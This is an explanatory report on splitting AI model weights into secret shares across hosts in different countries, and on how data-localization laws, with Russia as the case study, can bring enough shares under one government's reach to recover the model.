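# How data-localization laws can force every share of a split AI model into one country

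## What weight shares are and what localization rules require

Data-localization laws require that data stay in a country, or that work on the data happen there. Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for splitting information among several holders so that none of them can read it alone. A developer who wants to serve an AI model in many countries without giving any one government the chance to take it can split the model this way among servers in different countries. A localization rule can force those servers into a single country.

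A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A large language model has billions of them. The model consists of these weights and a fairly short program for combining them. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and copy it for the price of disk space. The developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password.

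Serving a model normally means loading the weights onto the machine that answers requests. A government with power over that machine could get at the weights through a court order, a licence condition, pressure on local staff or a raid. The fear that governments will do this rests more on analogy than on precedent. Shahbaz, Funk and Hackl (2020), in *User Privacy or Cyber Sovereignty?*, a study for the civil-liberties organisation Freedom House, argued that domestic storage puts user data within a government's legal reach and makes surveillance easier. They were writing about people's messages and locations, but weights on the same server are no harder to reach. Source code is a closer analogy, and officials who can demand it may see no reason to treat weights differently. Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler (2025), in *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices*, surveyed 146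 countries and found that 40 can require companies to disclose source code in some circumstances without promising to keep it confidential. Another 11 can require disclosure but promise confidentiality.

### Splitting a weight into shares

Suppose a developer scales and rounds one weight to the whole number 42, then splits it into three shares. The arithmetic uses only the numbers from 0 to 99 and wraps around after 99, as a clock does after 12 (mathematicians call this working modulo 100). The first two shares are random numbers, say 17 and 88. The third is the number that brings the total back to the weight, which is 42 − 17 − 88 = −63, or 37 after wrapping around. The three shares add up to 142, which wraps around to 42. Each share goes to a different host, meaning an organisation that runs a server holding a weight share, and no host keeps the original weight.

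Suppose a thief steals 17 and 88. If the missing piece is 37, the weight is 42. If it is 38, the weight is 43, and if it is 95, the weight is 0. Each of the hundred possible weights fits exactly one missing piece. The random draw was equally likely to produce 17 and 88 whatever the weight was, so the thief has no reason to prefer one weight to another, and more computing power would not help. The same is true if the thief steals either of the other pairs.

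*SecP-Tuning* (2025), a paper on adapting language models while their weights stay split, describes the two-part version, in which one server gets a random number *r* and the other gets the secret minus *r*. Real systems use a far larger range than 0 to 99. One set of experiments in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) used 64-bit integers, which wrap around after about 18 billion billion. Shares stored this way can take up more space than the original weights. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a single share of it takes up 800 gigabytes at eight bytes per weight.

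The developer also has to generate new random numbers for every weight. If it reuses 17 and 88 for a neighbouring weight of 45, the third piece comes out as 40, and the host that holds both 37 and 40 can tell that the two weights differ by 3.

If recovering a weight requires every share, one failed or hostile host disables the whole model. A threshold scheme avoids this by requiring only a set number of shares, called the threshold, which can be lower than the number of hosts. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. For a threshold of two, it relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

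The weight is again 42, but the arithmetic is now modulo 101 because the method needs a prime number. A line has height 42 at position 0 and a random slope, say 30. Its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 72, 102 and 132, which wrap around to 72, 1 and 31. These are the shares held by hosts 1, 2 and 3. Any two hosts can recover the weight together. Hosts 1 and 2, for example, subtract 72 from 1 to get −71, which wraps to the slope, 30, and then subtract 30 from 72 to get 42. Host 1 alone cannot determine the weight, because for every possible weight, exactly one slope gives a height of 72 at position 1.

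The three additive pieces from the first example can serve the same purpose. One host holds 17 and 88, the next holds 88 and 37, and the last holds 37 and 17. Each host lacks one piece, but any two hosts together have all three. The pair of numbers each host holds counts as one share.

With *n* hosts and a threshold of *t*, the weights survive the loss of up to *n* − *t* hosts and stay secret as long as an adversary controls no more than *t* − 1. For example, three hosts with a threshold of three keep the weights secret even if two are compromised, but the weights are lost if any host fails. Lowering the threshold to two lets the weights survive one failure, but they stay secret only if no more than one host is compromised. Each time a developer lowers the threshold by one to guard against outages, a government needs control of one fewer host to recover the weights.

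### The non-collusion assumption

All of this depends on the non-collusion assumption, which is that too few hosts will pool their shares, willingly or under orders, to reach the threshold. Mathematics cannot enforce this. If two hosts secretly combine their shares, the third host sees no trace of it, and the developer may never find out.

The choice of hosts can support the assumption. Liu and colleagues describe the usual standard, in which each party sits in its own trust domain and no administrator or point of attack is common to all of them. In practice, engineers often insist on different cloud companies, or at least different regions of one company's cloud. Liu and colleagues reject placing all the servers in one cloud data centre under separate accounts, because a malicious employee there could read every server's memory and defeat the scheme.

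Their concern is with cloud companies and administrators. By extension, it also applies to governments, because a state that can give orders to every host is in the same position as that employee and can use police to enforce those orders. Placing hosts under different governments is meant to prevent this. If the threshold is two and each of three countries has one host, no government can recover the weights by acting only within its own borders. It would need cooperation from a foreign host or help from another government, and rival governments have reasons to refuse.

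In *The Global Battle for Data Control*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) describes the American CLOUD Act as a claim to legal access to data wherever it is stored. An American court may therefore treat three servers in three countries as a single host if they all belong to one American cloud company. The assumption holds only if the hosts have separate owners and staff as well as separate addresses.

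No developer is publicly known to serve a frontier model from secret-shared weights. Any account of how localization law would apply to such a deployment has to rest on statutes and cryptography, because there is no court case to check it against.

### Three kinds of localization rule

Data localization has no agreed definition. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, an OECD paper by Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023), counts only explicit requirements to store or process data within the country. Other writers include any restriction that makes companies more likely to store or process data there. For someone deciding where to put servers, the useful distinction is between rules on storage, processing and facilities.

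A storage rule requires that data, or a copy of it, stay in the country. British company law is a mild example. As Del Giovane and colleagues read it, a firm may keep its accounting information abroad as long as a copy remains in the United Kingdom. Storage rules usually exist so that a regulator or tax inspector can see the records, and they leave the company free to do its computing elsewhere.

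A processing rule requires that computation on the data happen in the country. According to Geist's summary of an American government report on trade barriers, Hungary lets state and local government bodies process data only in systems operated on Hungarian territory, though providers of critical services have some room to use other EU countries. The World Bank's *Digital Trade Regulatory Readiness*, a report on a database of digital-trade laws, takes local processing to mean that all handling of the data happens in the country, including updating or anonymizing it. Feeding a citizen's file to a language model would likely fall under that definition. The servers that hold the weight shares also do the computation for each request, so a processing rule can require the shares to be in the country too.

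A facility rule governs who owns or operates the data centre, or who holds its keys, and so determines whose employees can physically reach the machines. France's SecNumCloud scheme, as Geist summarises it, reserves sensitive government data for cloud companies that are beyond the reach of foreign law and at least 61 percent EU-owned. South Korea's cloud certification scheme requires operations staff based in Korea and domestic encryption algorithms.

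One law can do several of these things. According to Del Giovane and colleagues, Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 calls for data to be managed, processed and stored in Indonesia, with an exception where the storage technology is not available there.

A rule that only sets conditions on transfers abroad does not require data to stay in the country. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets companies send personal data abroad under approved contract terms or to a country whose protections the European Commission judges adequate, as it judged Japan's in January 2019. A company that meets the conditions can keep its server, and a weight share on it, outside the EU. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, likewise treats transfer limits and localization as separate measures. But Del Giovane and colleagues point out that a complete ban on transfers,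 whatever the statute calls it, amounts to a requirement to store and process data at home.

Some governments require only access to data. Denmark used to require firms to keep their accounting records in the country, but since 2015 it has instead required them to make the records available to the authorities on request, wherever they are stored. This kind of rule suits both bookkeepers and developers with servers abroad, because it doesn't require machines to be in a particular country.

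### Rules about data, and what they mean for weights

Legislators write localization rules about data and seldom mention model weights. Del Giovane and colleagues sorted the measures they found by the type of data covered, and model weights are not among the types they name. The largest groups were personal data (14 percent), business records and financial data (13 percent each), public-sector data (12 percent) and telecommunications data (11 percent). The rest covered 17 other types, including health data, scientific data and the loosely defined "critical data".

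Broadly worded localization rules might still cover weight shares. OECD's *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross‑Border Flow of Non‑Personal Data* lists 124 measures that affect non-personal data, which is how a developer would probably describe its weights. South Korea, according to Geist, bars foreign cloud providers from handling work on "national core technology", a phrase that could include an advanced model. Another argument for covering weights is that they carry traces of the data used to train them. *SecP-Tuning* notes that parameters may encode statistical information from their source and so pose a privacy risk. But rules more commonly reach weights through the user's request. When the request contains personal or official data, the rule applies to the request, and the weights have to be in the same country because the computation needs them.

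### How common the rules are

Ferracane and colleagues published the widest recent count in November 2025, covering the laws of 146 countries as they stood in 2023. More than a hundred practitioners and researchers worked mainly from official gazettes, and a central team checked the results. The count includes 141 conditional transfer regimes, the most common type, along with 106 measures that ban transfers or require local processing, 44 that require local storage, and 18 that require companies to use or build particular data centres or servers in the country. One country can have many measures. China had 18 data transfer restrictions of various types, Indonesia 11, Saudi Arabia nine and India eight. Only 15 countries did not regulate transfers at all.

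ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank critical of localization, reported 144 restrictions in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. Using the OECD's narrower definition, Del Giovane and colleagues found 96 explicit localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023, about half of them adopted since 2015. More than two-thirds of these measures combined local storage with a ban on sending the data out. In both counts, strict rules outnumber mild ones, which is bad news for split weights.

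Rules that cover all personal data are much rarer. World Bank staff read the national laws of 118 countries and the laws of three American states, as of March 2024, and found 12 countries that localize all personal data, most by requiring local storage. They did not systematically review ministerial regulations, which probably contain many sector rules, so the figure is weak evidence about banking or health. The research firm Cullen International (2025) used a looser criterion in its benchmark of 14 jurisdictions and found that eight, a higher proportion, require local storage of at least some types of personal data.

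The World Bank's staff found no country that requires all data to be localized, and they describe economy-wide rules as rare and sector-specific rules as fairly common. This is less reassuring for the developer of a general-purpose model than for a company that handles one kind of record, because the model's users paste medical letters, bank statements and ministry drafts into the same text box.

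## How a duty to process in the country brings the shares together

When a user pastes in a medical letter, the model multiplies numbers derived from the letter by its weights. If the weights exist only as shares on separate servers, the servers have to do these multiplications together, without any of them seeing the letter or the weights. This is called multi-party inference. Every server that holds a working share helps process the letter, so a law that restricts where the letter may be processed also restricts where the shares may be.

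### A request's path through the servers

*SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes a typical system with two servers. The user's device turns the text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing it. The device splits each number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server, which already holds a share of the model's weights. The servers work through the model layer by layer, and the result of each layer stays split between them. At the end, each server sends its share of the answer to the device, which combines the two, so only the user sees the answer.

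Most of a language model's computation is addition and multiplication. Servers can add two numbers split into shares without communicating. Each server adds its share of one number to its share of the other, and the results are shares of the sum.

Multiplication is harder. The weight of 42 is again split into 17, 88 and 37 on three servers, with arithmetic that wraps around after 99. Say the request contains the number 2, which the user's device has split into 51, 20 and 31. If each server multiplies its own two shares, the total is 17 × 51 + 88 × 20 + 37 × 31 = 3,774, which wraps around to 74. The right answer is 84. The total is wrong because it leaves out products such as 17 × 20, whose factors are on different servers. To include them, the servers have to exchange something, but exchanging the shares themselves would reveal the secret.

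### One multiplication in small numbers

The standard solution comes from Donald Beaver's *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (1991). Before the request arrives, someone prepares a "Beaver triple", which consists of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*. If *a* is 65 and *b* is 9, then *c* is 585, or 85 after wrapping around. Each server gets one share of each number but doesn't know any of the three numbers themselves.

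Once the request arrives, each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight, and its share of *b* from its share of the request. The three servers send each other the results and add them up to learn that the weight minus *a* is 77 and the request minus *b* is 93. These are masked values, meaning numbers hidden by adding a random number (subtracting 65 is the same as adding 35 when the arithmetic wraps around at 100). Seeing 77 doesn't help a server guess the weight, because every possible weight fits exactly one value of *a*.

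The weight is 77 + *a* and the request is 93 + *b*, so their product is

(77 + *a*) × (93 + *b*) = 77 × 93 + 77*b* + 93*a* + *c*.

Every server knows 77 and 93 and has shares of *a*, *b* and *c*, so it can compute its share of the product on its own. Server 2 computes 6 + 77 × 71 + 93 × 12 = 6,589, which wraps around to 89. Only server 1 also adds 77 × 93, because the total should include that term once.

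| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 17 | 88 | 37 | 42 |
| Request | 51 | 20 | 31 | 2 |
| *a* | 30 | 12 | 23 | 65 |
| *b* | 44 | 71 | 94 | 9 |
| *c* | 58 | 6 | 21 | 85 |
| Weight − *a* (exchanged) | 87 | 76 | 14 | 77 |
| Request − *b* (exchanged) | 7 | 49 | 37 | 93 |
| Share of the product | 97 | 89 | 98 | 84 |

The last row adds up to 284, which wraps around to 84, or 42 × 2. No server has held the 42, the 2 or the 84.

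A real model repeats this for billions of weights. Independent multiplications can share a round of messages, but as Liu and colleagues explain, the servers must finish one round before starting any multiplication that uses its results. Steps other than addition and multiplication, such as the softmax function that turns scores into proportions, each take many exchanges. According to Zhang and colleagues, such steps account for more than 77 percent of the running time, and BERT-Base, a small language model that normally answers in under a second, can take more than a minute this way.

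The triples are a weak point. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a paper on speeding up two-server inference, requires fresh masks for every value, just as the developer needs fresh random numbers for every weight it splits. The paper assumes that a "dealer" keeps producing these masks, a common simplification in research papers. But a dealer knows that *a* is 65, and all three servers have the masked value, 77. Anyone with both numbers can add them and recover the weight, since 65 + 77 wraps around to 42. A government that controls the dealer and any one server can therefore read the weights, even though the threshold is three. The developer can avoid this by having the servers generate the triples jointly, which takes more computing and communication. Otherwise it has to choose the dealer's country as carefully as it chooses the hosts'.

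### Why the rule applies to every working share

Each server in the example received part of the request, computed on it and produced part of the answer. That is processing in the ordinary sense and under the World Bank's definition, which covers all handling of the data. A processing rule therefore applies to the servers holding 17, 88 and 37. The developer can't comply by putting only one of them in the country and calling it the main server.

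A regulator might accept that a random-looking share of a medical letter is no longer data about the patient, in which case the rule would not apply to the foreign servers. Otherwise, all three servers have to move into the country.

With a threshold scheme, a host can keep its share as a backup and take no part in answering requests. A processing rule wouldn't apply to an idle share, but leaving that share abroad doesn't protect the weights, because the working servers have enough shares without it. In the standard method built on Shamir's scheme, they have more than enough. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a secret hidden in a curve of degree *d* takes *d* + 1 shares to recover, but multiplying two such secrets takes at least 2*d* + 1 servers. For a straight line, *d* is 1. Two points determine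 a line, but multiplying the heights of two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Running the model therefore takes at least three servers, any two of which hold enough shares to steal the weights.

If a group of servers can answer every request without outside help, a government that controls the whole group can make it answer the government's own requests. The government would then have a working copy of the model, even if it never put the weights back together.

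Developers also have a reason to put the servers close together, because distance slows the computation. Liu and colleagues put the delay on long-distance links at between a few milliseconds and hundreds of milliseconds, and secret-shared computation incurs it in every round. They propose that the parties build separate data centres on the same city block, and they estimate, optimistically by their own account, that fast local networks and better software could make such systems up to a thousand times faster. They concede that neighbouring data centres may answer to the same political authority, and suggest a site straddling a national border for parties who distrust each other's governments. Without such a site, a developer that follows their advice puts every share in one country, as a processing rule would require.

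### Counting shares, one government at a time

To judge a deployment, a planner should list governments and ask how many shares each could get. A government's reach is the set of shares it can obtain by ordering, pressing or seizing from people and machines under its power. If the threshold is *t* and *R*(*g*) is the reach of government *g*, the weights are out of that government's hands as long as

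|*R*(*g*)| ≤ *t* − 1,

where the bars mean the number of different shares in the set. The condition has to hold for every government on the list. If two governments might cooperate, the planner combines their reaches and counts again.

Suppose a developer uses two-of-three sharing, with one independent host each in the United States, Japan and Switzerland. Each government can reach only one share, so none can obtain the weights alone. Any two could obtain them by acting together, and these three countries are on good terms. A developer worried about joint requests could require all three shares, but then one failed host would stop the service.

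OpenADP's *Open Source Advanced Data Protection for Everyone* applies similar reasoning to encryption keys. The project splits a secret among independent servers in different jurisdictions, so a government must persuade operators in several countries before it can read a user's data. OpenADP presents this as a way to prevent secret mass surveillance while still allowing lawful cooperation between countries.

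Cryptographers more often assume that an attacker can corrupt any servers, up to a certain number. Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz (2002), in *Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services*, an IBM research report, consider this assumption appropriate for independent failures but not for malicious ones. For example, a police force can visit two offices in the same country in one morning, even though disks in those offices seldom fail on the same day.

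Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the number with a list in 1997. Their "adversary structure" contains every set of servers that an attacker might corrupt together, along with all the smaller sets inside it. For a split model, the list would consist of the reaches of the various governments. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer (1999), in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, restate the main results, which tell a designer when the servers can compute any function securely even against an attacker with unlimited computing power:

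- If the attacker only reads what the corrupted servers see, secure computation is possible exactly when no two sets on the list together cover all the servers.
- If the attacker can also make those servers misbehave, no three sets may cover all the servers. The condition goes back to two sets if the servers have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message, and if the designer tolerates a tiny chance of error.

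The deployment in the United States, Japan and Switzerland meets the first condition, since any two of the governments can reach only two of the three hosts. Without a broadcast channel, it fails the stricter version of the second condition, because the three governments together can reach every host. Adding a fourth host in a fourth country would meet that version. Two servers under two governments fail even the first condition, so two-server systems also need either a dealer or encryption that a powerful enough computer could in principle break.

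Passing the share count is necessary for security but not sufficient. The security claims in *SecureRouter* and *SecP-Tuning* assume that the servers follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see. *SecP-Tuning* acknowledges that an attacker who breaks the protocol is more realistic, and that defending against one takes much more computation. A government that orders its one host to run altered software is such an attacker, so the papers' guarantees don't cover it.

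Listing the shares each country can reach can also show how to fix an unsafe deployment. Suppose there are five hosts, two in Japan and one in each of three other countries, and the threshold is two. Japan can reach two shares, so the deployment fails. If the developer gives both Japanese hosts the same share, Japan can reach only one, and if one of those hosts breaks down, the other can still take over.

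### Why rival companies in one country are not enough

A developer facing a processing rule might hire three competing companies in the country and give each a share. This protects well against thieves. If each company has an independent 5 percent chance per year of a break-in that exposes its share, the chance that thieves get at least two shares in the same year, enough to meet a threshold of two, is about 0.7 percent. With a threshold of three, they need all three shares, and the chance falls to about one in 8,000.

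Having separate companies control the shares matters more than keeping the shares on separate machines. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) describe a developer that rents servers from different cloud providers but administers all of them itself, so anyone who steals the developer's credentials can collect every share. They found a similar flaw in companies that look after cryptocurrency, many of which split the signing key among several secure devices that one company sets up and maintains. They would prefer separate organisations to be in control.

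Getting separate organisations to run the servers takes effort. Dauterman and colleagues report that Meta at first needed months to bring each new advertiser into its system for joint computation. They also describe two systems that did have separate organisations running the servers. In one, which collected usage statistics from the Firefox browser, the browser's makers ran one server and the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group ran the other. In the other, the same nonprofit and the US National Institutes of Health each ran a server for statistics from Covid-19 exposure apps. A dishonest employee at one organisation could not have read the data in either system. But all three organisations were American, and the National Institutes of Health is part of the US government.

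Competition between cloud companies doesn't protect against a state as it does against theft. Liu and colleagues argue that large cloud companies would be reluctant to collude because the damage to their reputations would probably outweigh the value of the stolen data. That is persuasive when collusion is voluntary, but one ministry can send the same order to all three rivals. A company that obeys a court order can tell its customers that it had no choice, and if the order is secret, it can't tell them anything.

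The break-in figures are then a poor guide to the total risk. If there is a 2 percent chance per year that the state orders all three companies to hand over their shares, the yearly risk to the weights is at least 2 percent, however good the companies' security is. Hiring ten more domestic companies and raising the threshold to 13 would make theft nearly impossible but would not reduce the chance of a state order.

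### The weakest deployment

If a developer keeps its sound deployment in the United States, Japan and Switzerland but adds a second one in country X to meet a strict processing rule, the government of X can still get the weights. The second deployment splits the same weights again, with new random numbers, among three hosts in X. Because the random numbers are new, one share from X and one from Japan are useless together. But the government of X can reach all three hosts there and needs only two of their shares to rebuild the weights.

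The government recovers the whole model, the same one that serves users in Tokyo and Zurich. The hosts in the first deployment have done nothing wrong, and their users' requests are still private, but someone else now has the weights they are guarding. Every deployment of the same weights therefore has to keep the number of shares within any one government's reach too small to recover the model.

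Spreading copies of a file across countries helps protect it from censorship. Anderson (1997), in *The Eternity Service*, imagined a storage system that could withstand a judge's order to delete a file, or an intelligence agency willing to use bribery, kidnapping and murder. In one version of the design, the system keeps a hundred copies of a file around the world but records where only ten of them are, so if a court destroys those ten, ninety survive. Secret model weights have to be protected from disclosure instead, and every additional deployment that one government can open is another chance to lose them.

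Each additional single-country deployment raises the chance of losing the model. Suppose a developer runs five, each with a hypothetical, independent 2 percent chance per year of losing the weights. The chance that all five stay secure for a year is 0.98^5, or about 90.4 percent. That leaves about a 9.6 percent chance of losing the model in one year, and about 40 percent over five years.

In practice, the risks differ between countries and are correlated. A trade war might prompt several governments to act in the same year. If each country's own risk stays the same, this clustering lowers the chance that at least one government succeeds. The differences between countries matter more for planning. If four countries each carry a risk of 0.5 percent a year and the fifth carries 10 percent, the combined risk is 11.8 percent a year. Withdrawing from the fifth country lowers it to about 2 percent,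 while halving the risk in each of the other four lowers it only to about 10.9 percent.

### Reach beyond the border

A map of the servers shows the minimum number each government can reach, because a government can also reach servers abroad through people and companies at home.

A country's most direct way to reach shares held abroad is through staff who live within its borders. If an engineer in country X has an administrator's login for the servers in Tokyo and Zurich, X's police can demand the login or threaten the engineer to get the two shares stored there. Russian officials have threatened employees of foreign technology companies in this way. Removing the login before any demand arrives is a better defence than relying on the engineer to refuse.

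A state can also put pressure on a company through its money and permits. When Lavabit, an encrypted email service, shut down in 2013 during a legal fight over its keys, security researchers discussed whether better design could have defeated the court order. In a comment on *A Court Order Is an Insider Attack*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, one reader objected that a state can revoke a company's licence, fine it or jail its owner, whatever the software does. A blog comment is a weak source, but it is hard to dispute that states have these powers. They can use them against foreign hosts too, if those hosts have customers, bank accounts or a licence in the country.

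The strength of this pressure depends on how much of its revenue a host earns in X. A host that earns 1 percent there can afford to leave, but one that earns 40 percent probably can't. A cautious planner would first count the shares a government could seize, then count those it could get by threatening a company with losses. A deployment that is safe only by the first count depends on how much money its hosts are willing to give up.

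Ownership can extend a government's reach to a company with no local business. A Swiss subsidiary of an American cloud company has its servers in Switzerland, but its parent appoints its directors and may run the system its engineers log into. The CLOUD Act applies to data stored abroad, including the subsidiary's share. In the deployment with a threshold of two, replacing the independent Swiss host with such a subsidiary raises the number of shares the United States can demand from one to two, and the deployment fails even though no server has moved. Switzerland still has authority over the machine, so two governments can now demand the subsidiary's share.

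If the developer keeps a complete copy of the model at headquarters, its home government can reach the weights without going through any host. The developer's control over software updates is nearly as dangerous. Dauterman and colleagues warn that a developer who can push updates can also insert a backdoor that would be very hard to detect, and suggest that the developer might give up the ability to push updates for highly sensitive uses. A government that can give the developer orders could use such an update to collect every share. Splitting the weights among foreign hosts can't protect them from the developer's own government unless the developer deals with both problems.

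The following counts assume that it has done so, and that two of three shares recover the weights.

| Arrangement | United States | Japan | Switzerland | Country X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One independent host each in the United States, Japan and Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but an American company owns the Swiss host | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same as the first, but an engineer in X can log into the Japanese and Swiss servers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
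| Three hosts in X, all locally owned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Three hosts in X, with American, Japanese and Swiss parent companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three hosts in X, all owned by one American company | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Moving the servers to X gives X's government all three shares in each of the last three arrangements. Governments often justify localization as protection from foreign surveillance, and it takes the shares away from the other three states if the hosts are locally owned, but with foreign-owned hosts it only adds X's government to those that could already make demands. A developer that moves its servers to X and keeps its usual American cloud provider has the worst result in the table, because either of two governments can recover the weights on its own.

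## Russia: from storing personal data to processing AI requests at home

Since 2015, Russia has required personal data to be stored in the country, and in July 2026 it added a rule that two favoured classes of AI model must process requests there. A foreign developer can follow the storage rule while keeping every weight share abroad, but it can't meet the processing rule even by moving all its servers to Moscow, because the model's developer must be under Russian control. The greater dangers to split weights are an exemption in the 2026 law and Russian officials' pressure on foreign companies' staff.

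### What the personal data law requires

Law 242-FZ of July 2014, in force since September 2015, added a fifth part to Article 18 of the personal data law, 152-FZ. This part required companies collecting personal data from Russian citizens to use databases in Russia to record, organise, accumulate, store, update and retrieve that data. Exceptions cover treaty obligations, court proceedings, some public services, journalism and science.

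The law's general definition of processing also includes using, transferring and deleting data, which are not on this list. Running a language model on a patient's letter is most naturally a use of the letter, and Article 18(5) doesn't specify where use has to happen. Article 18(5) is therefore a storage rule, although its wording covers more than storage.

Law 23-FZ turned the duty into a ban from 1 July 2025. Nobody may now use databases outside Russia for those six operations while collecting citizens' data. The old wording required a Russian database but didn't mention foreign ones, so a company could argue for writing each new record to both at once, which is now hard to argue.

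The ban still applies to collection, and later transfers remain possible. In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, an analysis for the law firm Lidings, Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) read the rule as requiring the initial collection to go through a database in Russia. They warn that later processing by a foreign AI model may count as a cross-border transfer, which the company must report to Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator.

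Since March 2023, Roskomnadzor has had ten working days to review a company's notice that it plans to send personal data abroad, and it can restrict or forbid the transfer. The company may start sending data as soon as it gives notice if the destination is on Russia's list of countries that adequately protect personal data. For other countries, it must wait for the review to end. Switzerland is on the list and the United States is not, so a developer with hosts in both would have to wait before using the American ones.

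These details are changing. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed Bill 951518-8 on 8 July 2026, the same day as the AI law. Thotahewage and Tarasenko describe it as an update to some rules on cross-border transfers, so a developer should check the notice procedure against the amended text before filing.

### A Russian database with every share abroad

Suppose the developer that has one host each in the United States, Japan and Switzerland, with a threshold of two, wants to serve Russian users. It adds a server in Moscow that holds no weight share. The server records a patient's letter in a local database, splits the letter into random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each foreign host. The hosts run the model together and return their pieces of the answer. Russia can't get any weight shares through the server, so the deployment passes the share-count test.

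The patient gets much less protection, because the Moscow server receives the whole letter and keeps a copy. Russian officials can read the letter even though they can't obtain the model.

Splitting the letter on the patient's device and sending the pieces straight abroad would restore privacy, but it might break the law. A later section discusses whether a random-looking piece of a letter is still personal data. If it is, the foreign hosts would be collecting personal data without using a Russian database. To be safe, a developer would have to record the letter in Russia first.

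The developer also has to check that the Moscow server holds no part of the model. Some systems convert text into embeddings before splitting it, so the server doing the conversion needs a readable table of numbers for every word or word fragment the model knows. With 100,000 entries of 8,000 numbers each, the table contains 800 million weights. That is less than 1 percent of a model with 100 billion weights, and the table can't run the model on its own, but the developer would be storing it unprotected in Russia. The hosts can instead look up the embeddings jointly, which takes more computing.

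### What happens to companies that refuse

LinkedIn had no office in Russia and kept its Russian users' data abroad. Roskomnadzor sued, and a Moscow district court ruled against the company in August 2016. An appeal court upheld the decision on 10 November, and a week later Roskomnadzor ordered internet providers to block the site. LinkedIn lost its Russian users but did not move its servers to Russia.

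Officials later turned to fines, which a December 2019 law set at up to 6 million rubles for a first offence and 18 million for a repeat. In February 2020 a Moscow court fined Twitter and Facebook 4 million rubles each, about $63,000 at the time. In August 2021 it fined Twitter another 17 million and Facebook 15 million. These sums are small for such companies, and a developer could pay them for years without giving up a share of the model. A block costs more, but it also leaves the foreign shares where they are.

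A law signed on 1 July 2021 added further penalties. VATupdate's *Russia's law on activities of foreign internet companies in Russia* (2021) summarises the law, which lets officials ban a foreign internet company from advertising, receiving payments, appearing in search results, or collecting personal data and transferring it abroad. The last ban would shut down the deployment just described, since every request has to leave Russia.

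The same law requires owners of sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day to open a branch, representative office or subsidiary in Russia. A popular AI service could therefore keep every share of its model abroad and still have to place staff in Russia.

### Threats to staff and demands for keys

In September 2021, Russian officials wanted Apple and Google to remove an app that allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made to coordinate protest votes. According to a *Washington Post* investigation published in March 2022, agents came to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to have the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents, whom company officials believed to be from the Federal Security Service (FSB), came to her room. Apple's main representative in Moscow went through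 something similar. Both companies removed the app on 17 September, the first day of the parliamentary election.

A developer might respond by blocking employees in Russia from logging into the foreign servers. That helps only if the agents want to use the employee's own access. In 2021 the agents used employees as leverage over the companies they worked for. A developer that can order its three hosts to release their shares could likewise have to choose between an employee's freedom and protecting its weights. Russia could then obtain three shares, even though all the servers are abroad.

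The simplest defence is to have no staff in Russia, but the 2021 law rules this out for large services. The developer can instead give up its own power to collect the shares, for example through contracts that require each host to refuse its requests for them. The developer then has nothing to surrender, as long as it also keeps no complete copy of the model and can't take the shares through a software update, but agents may not believe this.

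The episode shows that such threats can work, but it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to threats aimed at its model. Apple or Google loses little by removing an app and can restore it later. A company can't take back stolen weights, so it would have more reason to resist.

The Yarovaya law, a package of Russian anti-terrorism amendments from July 2016, also requires services that handle users' electronic messages to give the FSB whatever is needed to decode them. In 2017 the FSB demanded this information for six users of the messaging service Telegram. Telegram refused, arguing that the keys to its end-to-end encrypted chats exist only on users' devices. A court fined it 800,000 rubles, and in April 2018 another court ordered Telegram blocked. Roskomnadzor lifted the block in June 2020. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) that a duty to decrypt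 end-to-end encrypted messages violates the right to privacy. But Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by then and doesn't carry out the court's new judgments.

An AI service receives and processes messages from its users, so the FSB could plausibly apply the duty to one. The damage would depend on the key:

- The key to the Moscow database exposes users' requests and no weights.
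- The key to traffic between two hosts exposes masked values, which reveal nothing about the weights on their own.
- The key to one host's disk exposes one share, if the FSB can also get the disk.
- The keys to the links over which the developer first sent out the shares expose the whole model to anyone who recorded that traffic.

If the system uses a dealer, the dealer's links to the hosts are just as sensitive, because the random numbers it sends can unmask the weights. A developer can protect both kinds of link by using temporary keys that each side erases after the session and by keeping the traffic off Russian networks.

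### What the 2026 AI law adds

The AI law began as a much stricter bill. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that the government cut it from 21 articles to 13 and dropped a requirement for favoured models to be trained only on Russian data. The government also dropped a ban on cross-border AI services, according to law firm Denuo's summary, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) says the signed law was officially published on Sunday, 26 July.

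The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as well as Russia's YandexGPT and GigaChat. Splitting a model into shares wouldn't take it below the threshold, since the hosts together still run all the parameters.

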